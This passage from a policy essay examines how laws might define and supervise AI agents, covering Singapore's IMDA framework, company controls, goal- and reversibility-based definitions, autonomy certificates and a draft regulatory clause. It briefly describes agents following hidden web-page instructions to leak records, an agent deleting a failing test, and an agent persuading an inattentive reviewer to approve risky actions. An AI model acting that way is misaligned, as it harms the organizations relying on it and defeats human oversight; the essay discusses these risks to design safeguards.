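The argument is philosophical, so it is not evidence that offices using such agendas make fewer mistakes. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules still approved many unrequested actions when asked, which is a reason for caution. The permit office would gain little from an agenda that referred every difficult question back to the same busy officer. The paper presents advance limits as a complement to live review, so the office would still need both.

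### Singapore's recommended order of controls

IMDA's framework covers limits on what an agent can access before it covers human approval. IMDA advises organizations to decide first whether a task suits an agent, and then to give the agent only the tools and data the task requires. It prefers limits that the software enforces to instructions that the model may ignore. For example, if an agent must not use a tool, the organization should block the tool instead of telling the agent to avoid it.

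For the permit office, this means giving the agent its own account, so that its entries can be told apart from the officer's in the register. The account should belong to a named person or department, and its access should expire when it is no longer needed. The agent should have no more authority than the person it acts for, so that an officer who is not allowed to approve commercial buildings cannot have the agent approve them.

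IMDA then recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. The office could require approval before a refusal, or when the agent opens a file outside its normal work. Managers should track how often officers change the agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. If officers approve nearly every decision within five seconds, managers have a reason to investigate. If no officer is available, the system should block the action by default.

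Before launch, the office should test the controls by trying to bypass them. For example, a tester could ask the agent to change another applicant's file and check that the register blocks the change. The office should then introduce the agent gradually and watch for unexpected behavior. IMDA also recommends reviewing changes to the system, since an update to one agent can affect others connected to it.

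The framework's case studies show several ways to combine these measures. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its own IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review is realistic:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets and access requests | Act after the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
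| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes and production releases | Nothing |

Dayos decides how much supervision is needed by assessing risk, whereas a supervision test uses the amount of supervision to decide whether a risk assessment is needed. Some of the company's classifications are debatable, however. It describes every request in the largest group as fully reversible, but that group includes requests for access. If staff withdraw a person's access to a confidential file, the person still knows what they read in it.

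Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits its payroll agent more tightly. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them. The agent receives only reference codes, never salaries or bank details, so an attacker who tricked it could not make it reveal them. Because the limits are set in advance, nobody has to notice a bad payment as the agent attempts it. A wrong payment could still go through if it kept the total below the maximum.

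Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, relies more on approval. It can read files freely but needs the user's approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. Approval for a particular shell command can be permanent, which reduces prompts but means nobody reviews the command the next time it runs. The system therefore monitors commands for signs of an attack and can ask for approval even if the user has approved a similar command before.

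At OCBC's private bank in Singapore, agents extract information from customers' financial documents and draft a memo on where the customers' wealth came from. The agents start only when a set workflow triggers them. Human reviewers check the financial data and approve the final memo. A mistake in the memo could still influence whether the bank accepts a customer, but the agents cannot make that decision.

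These companies described their own systems, and the framework does not report independent tests of the controls. The examples show that a company can require a reviewer and also limit an agent's tools, records and authority. Each company may have had commercial or security reasons for doing so, so the examples do not establish that Singapore's definition was the cause.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, helped develop a proposal that would move some checks from people to software. On July 3, 2026, it published a white paper with financial and technology companies on safeguards for AI agents in finance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). As Family Wealth Report describes it, the proposed system would verify and record an agent's action before the agent carries it out, because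 agents can work faster than people can intervene.

A similar check in the permit office could compare each draft decision with the zoning rules and the agent's permissions in less than a second, and it would work the same way on the last file of the day as on the first. But IMDA notes that some risks are hard to express as fixed rules and may require another AI model to detect. For example, a fixed rule can reject an extension that is a meter too tall, but it can't easily detect that an applicant has altered the drawing to make the extension look shorter.

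## Definitions based on goals, actions and consequences

Legislators who do not want a law's coverage to depend on missing human oversight need another way to tell agents from other software. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several, each of which would have regulators examine something different.

| Basis for coverage | What a regulator must observe | Who can verify it | What it may wrongly include | What it may miss |
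|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness and related traits | Behavior on many tasks, or the model's internal workings | Evaluators with access to the system | Thermostats and other simple controllers | Strong agents that use their abilities unevenly |
| Four-part profile | Autonomy, effects, goals and range of tasks | The developer and the organization running the agent | Self-directed programs confined to a game | Agents whose effects do not fit the categories |
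| Action scope | Tools, permissions and data access | The organization running the agent | Ordinary scripts | Software that only advises people |
| Delegated authority | How the system changes work and responsibility | The organization using the system | Routine office software | Permissions that staff do not know about |
| Use or effect | The system's purpose, or the harm it causes | Regulators and courts | Harmless tools in a listed field | Powerful tools outside the listed fields |

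### Goal-directedness and related traits

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, deliberately avoided a yes-or-no definition of an agent. They listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, a word they use more broadly than Safin and Balta do:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
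- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and compile the notes, whereas a more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic.

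Directness of impact is the characteristic that concerns supervision, but it is only one of four and is a matter of degree. Turning on the approval prompt makes the impact of the coding agent with production credentials less direct but does not change the other three characteristics. Low supervision is also not enough for agency. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but do only their intended job inside the factory, so they have autonomy without agency.

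*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent products, adopted these characteristics and looked for systems that show a combination of them "to some significant degree". That wording is precise enough for a catalogue, but a company facing fines would want to know how much of each characteristic counts as significant.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to put a number on one of the four. They compare an agent's results with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

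goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one test, an agent must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. The agent can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are imprecise. If an agent is skilled enough at measuring to average 17 cm, but takes too few measurements and averages 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. Most of the models available in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements.

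The score was designed to be separate from capability, which makes it a poor basis for deciding which agents a law should cover. A law with a threshold of 0.8 would cover a weak agent that does its best and scores 1, but would exempt a strong agent that makes half an effort and scores 0.5, even though the strong agent could still delete a customer database.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their main example, a mouse in a maze walks to the cheese. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behavior fits all three. Coding agents raise the same difficulty. An agent that makes a failing test pass may have been trying to repair the program or only to get rid of the error message, and the difference matters if it deleted the test.

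Definitions based on goals can also cover simple controllers such as thermostats. *Agents and Devices* (2018) places the thermostat on a "knife edge" between agent and device, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" describe it about equally simply. *Discovering Agents* (2022) counts a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, since its designers would have built it differently for a different heater. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having that goal. A law covering everything that "pursues a goal" would need a further condition to exclude heating systems.

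*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with probes of a model's internal representations. Most companies that buy an agent lack the access these probes require, so in practice the regulator would depend on the model's developer.

Legislators can avoid most of these problems by considering only goals that somebody has assigned. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent as deciding which actions to take to pursue the goals it is given, whereas an ordinary process follows a program. That agent runs "under human oversight", so a supervised system can qualify. A regulator could test a product by giving it a goal and seeing whether it works out its own steps. A thermostat would fail this test, and a customer service bot that picks from five scripted replies would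 be borderline.

### A profile with four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents as acting "with limited external control", but they then grade autonomy along with three other properties, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much a system can change with the kind of environment it works in. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new ones without limit, and generality is the range of tasks the system can handle. They give four examples:

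| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy in this table, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat them alike.

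Efficacy is harder to apply to software agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between simulated environments, physical environments, and "mediated" environments, in which a system affects the world only through people. The coding agent with its prompt off fits none of these well, because it works on a live database rather than a simulation, doesn't handle physical objects, and has no person between it and the data. Turning the prompt on arguably makes the environment mediated, which could lower the agent's efficacy as well as its autonomy, so the same supervision would be counted twice.

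The read-only monitor that posts summaries of new legislation is also hard to rate for efficacy. A system that can only observe has an efficacy of 0 in every environment. But ChatGPT-3.5 has an efficacy of 2 because its text can influence what people think and decide, and the monitor's summaries could do that too.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as a starting point. They suggest that it could include speed and reversibility, and acknowledge that choosing reliable measures will take much more work. They also note that a profile changes when developers add tools or memory, or put the same model to a new use, and recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. A developer therefore could not issue one profile valid for every customer.

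### Action scope and reversibility

A list of tools and permissions is much easier to inspect than a goal. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which followed a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts agents by whether they can only read, can make limited changes or can write freely, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. A coding agent in a trusted repository has write access in a trusted environment. An online research agent can only read, but its environment is untrusted because a web page could contain hidden instructions.

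Some industries have more detailed lists. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes of action. They start with reading data and drafting text, and go on to releasing payments, filing official reports and changing access rights. The last class is creating other agents or giving them credentials, which can multiply all the other actions. Each agent has a set of permitted actions and a set of prohibited ones. Evaluators must also test agents together, because a group may be able to do things that no single agent can.

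The organization running an agent can produce such a list, and a regulator can compare it with the agent's actual credentials. *Revisable by Design* (2026) goes further and scores each task by how reversible its actions are. This depends on the tools available, so the organization would know the score before the agent started.

Whether an action is reversible can be harder to establish than that suggests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Their five classes run from R0, which includes read-only calls, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. To count as exactly reversible, an action must meet three conditions:

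- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever is acting can restore that state without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Many tools carry labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could convert these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their draft ratings for 118. Using the makers' labels, their system would have skipped human approval for 20 tools that needed it under the draft ratings and required it for 41 that did not. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model. After the review, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. The review was not independent, and neither set of ratings is known to be right. But if the people who wrote the categories disagree with their own draft on about half the ratings reviewed, companies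 and regulators will disagree too.

Their experiments also show that whether a change can be undone cleanly depends on context. Restoring an old copy of a file wiped out work that someone else had since added. The standard way to undo a saved change in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, did not fully restore a merge that was under way.

A definition based on action scope alone would also cover a lot of ordinary software. A nightly script that deletes expired accounts can destroy as much data as the coding agent, but it always follows the same steps. An assessment of action scope is also valid only for the system's current tools, so it goes out of date if, for example, a company gives the legislation monitor an email account.

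### CSIS's questions about delegated authority

In the brief that compared industry definitions, CSIS proposed classifying an agent by how it changes an organization's decisions. Its scheme covers six topics. A company might answer as follows for the coding agent:

| Topic | What it covers | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the workflow | Whether the system generates options, passes on information or carries out decisions | It writes and runs changes to the live database |
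| Delegated authority | What it can start alone and what needs approval | It reads logs alone, but an engineer approves changes |
| Team structure | Which people and other agents it works with | One engineer and a testing agent |
| Accountability | Who is responsible when it acts | The head of operations |
| Temporal scope | How earlier design and workflow choices shape its output | The vendor's default settings, and access rules from last year |
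| Human practice | Which routines it disrupts | Engineers no longer ask a colleague to check their changes |

The last answer could reveal a danger that a list of permissions would not. The questions also apply to software that only gives advice. If staff always follow a planning tool's recommendations, the tool's influence appears under workflow and human practice, even though it cannot change anything itself.

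CSIS wrote the scheme mainly for defense agencies, which can refuse to buy a product until they get answers. It recommends that vendors supply "agent capability sheets" and that test plans be based on them. Agents with high autonomy that use tools on critical systems would be tested with realistic scenarios and simulated attacks, while advisory tools could have lighter tests. A vendor can list its product's tools but does not know who will supervise the product or which routines it will replace. A regulator responsible for thousands of companies would have to interview staff to check the answers, which still would not clearly show whether a law covers the agent. The questions are better suited to setting duties for agents that a law already covers.

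### Rules without an "agent" category

Legislators may not need to define agents at all. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), ends with a chapter on when not to define AI. It recommends considering rules about conduct, harm and institutional roles, since discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy all existed before modern AI. For example, a law could require every company that stores customer records to keep a tested backup. The law would apply whether a coding agent, a script or an engineer deleted the records, so nobody would have to decide whether the agent was supervised.

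Such rules may also last longer. According to the handbook's history of definitions, the OECD updated its definition of an AI system after the release of ChatGPT, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed US law that covers systems according to the decisions they affect, needed no update. However, because the Act is only a proposal, its definition has not been tested in court.

Rules of this kind can miss dangers that are specific to agents. A law requiring backups does not stop an agent from following hidden instructions in a web page and sending customer records to a stranger. If legislators penalize the harm, regulators may learn of the problem only after the harm has occurred. Listing regulated uses, as the EU AI Act does, lets duties apply earlier but leaves out powerful tools with no listed use. Gardhouse and colleagues also criticize rules designed around a discrete product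 for assuming that a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use, because an agent's risks depend heavily on where and how people deploy it.

### Autonomy certificates

A legal definition based on goals, actions or consequences can still take account of supervision. The definition of AI in a 2018 US defense law, reproduced by Adams and colleagues, mentions systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight". But a system can also qualify on other grounds, one of which covers software agents that achieve goals by planning and acting. Adding a reviewer therefore does not take such an agent outside the definition.

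Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would have an outside body test an agent's supervision. A developer would give the certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the argument.

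Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the coding agent a new tool for editing databases, it would have to renew the certificate, although a minor change could go through a faster review. This deals with the problem of changing tools but adds paperwork, and a company that adds a tool every week might never have a valid certificate for long.

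A certificate would show that the agent stops to ask for approval, but not that anyone reads the request. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents that need approval only for important steps. They also suggest that an agent with harmful aims could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. A certificate is therefore useful evidence about the agent's part in supervision, but the company using the agent would have to supply evidence about its reviewers.

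### A two-step design

A rule could use goals and action scope to decide coverage, and the quality of supervision to adjust the duties. UN Regulation 171 takes a similar approach to supervised driving systems. A short clause for software agents might look like this:

> This rule applies to an organization that runs an AI system if the system chooses its own steps towards a goal it is given and has permission to do any of the following, with or without a person's approval: delete or overwrite records outside its own workspace, transfer money, change access rights, or send non-public information outside the organization. The organization must limit those permissions to what the task needs, log the system's actions, test its ability to recover from mistakes, and report serious incidents. An independent assessor must test the system every year, unless the system needs a person's approval for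 every action listed above and tests in the past six months show that the organization's reviewers stop at least 90% of harmful actions. The organization must check whether this rule applies whenever it gives the system a new tool, permission or source of data.

Unlike the July wording of SB 1106, the clause covers an agent whether or not a human approves its actions. It also lists types of action instead of covering everything "irreversible". If coverage depended on reversibility, a company with good backups could argue that its coding agent was exempt and then stop keeping logs. A test based on human supervision has the same flaw. The clause instead makes the ability to recover a requirement. A company can still take an agent out of the rule's scope by removing its permissions, but then the agent cannot take the listed actions, however inattentive its reviewer is.

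| System | Covered | Duties in paragraph 2 | Yearly outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, approval prompt on, reviewers pass their tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coding agent, approval prompt on, reviewers fail or take no tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent, approval prompt off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupervised monitor that reads public legislation and adds posts to an internal dashboard | No | No | No |
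| The same monitor with access to confidential files and the open web | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row treats a system that only reads strictly because an agent can leak a file by including its contents in a request to a website. Waghmare and Sufi examined recordings of agents under attack, including 29 in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring approval for every write would have paused the agent in 18 of those 29. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks would have paused it in all 29. The recordings came from a single model on standard test tasks, so they do not show how often such leaks happen at work.

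The 90% figure is a placeholder, and legislators would also have to decide how many test actions to require. With 20 independent tests and a pass mark of 18, a team that catches 60% of harmful actions on average would have less than a 1% chance of passing, but a team that averages 90% would still fail about a third of the time. More tests would make the result fairer but take more of the reviewers' time.

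The clause would not cover software that only ranks job applicants or recommends targets, because such software takes none of the listed actions. Influence tests like those in automated-decision law suit these systems better, so the clause would supplement rules on particular uses, not replace them.

### Objections to the two-step design

Technology companies are likely to object to the burden on low-risk tools. CCIA (2026), an industry association, told NIST that federal policy should be "risk-based" because agents have such varied uses. CCIA describes an agent as a system that uses models to take actions towards a goal, without mentioning supervision, so its concern is with the duties more than the definition.

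The concern is reasonable. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss, and a later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. If such an agent could pay suppliers, the clause would cover it, and a yearly outside test might cost more than the agent could ever lose. Legislators could exempt an agent from that test if software limits its total spending to a small sum and it can take no other listed action. A calendar assistant that emails private details to outsiders is harder to exempt, because one message can do serious harm.

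Some evidence suggests that sorting actions more carefully need not add many interruptions. In 1,209 runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's stricter rule would have required 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule about writes, or roughly 1.6 per run in both cases. The comparison covers only approval requests, and the cost of logs, recovery tests and outside assessors remains unknown.

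Another objection is that companies lose a reason to keep people involved if the law covers supervised agents anyway. The third paragraph restores part of that incentive by rewarding review that works. Whether the reward is large enough depends on the costs of testing and review. If the outside test costs $50,000 a year and careful review takes an engineer two hours each working day, at $100 an hour, the company roughly breaks even. If review takes longer, the company may prefer to pay the assessor and let the agent run alone. For an agent that can do severe damage, legislators could require human approval of certain actions, so that the company could not pay for a test instead. The research on New York City's hiring law does not show how employers respond to such incentives, so any prediction about this one is a guess.

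Critics could also say that the clause replaces one vague threshold with several. People will argue about whether a program with many branches "chooses its own steps", and about where an agent's "workspace" ends. Official examples would help, as would a list of common tools that a regulator publishes and updates, though the disagreements in Waghmare and Sufi's ratings suggest that the list would be contentious. But a regulator can settle many of these disputes by inspecting permissions and running the product. To settle a dispute about "minimal" supervision, the regulator would need to know what a reviewer was doing each time the agent asked for approval.
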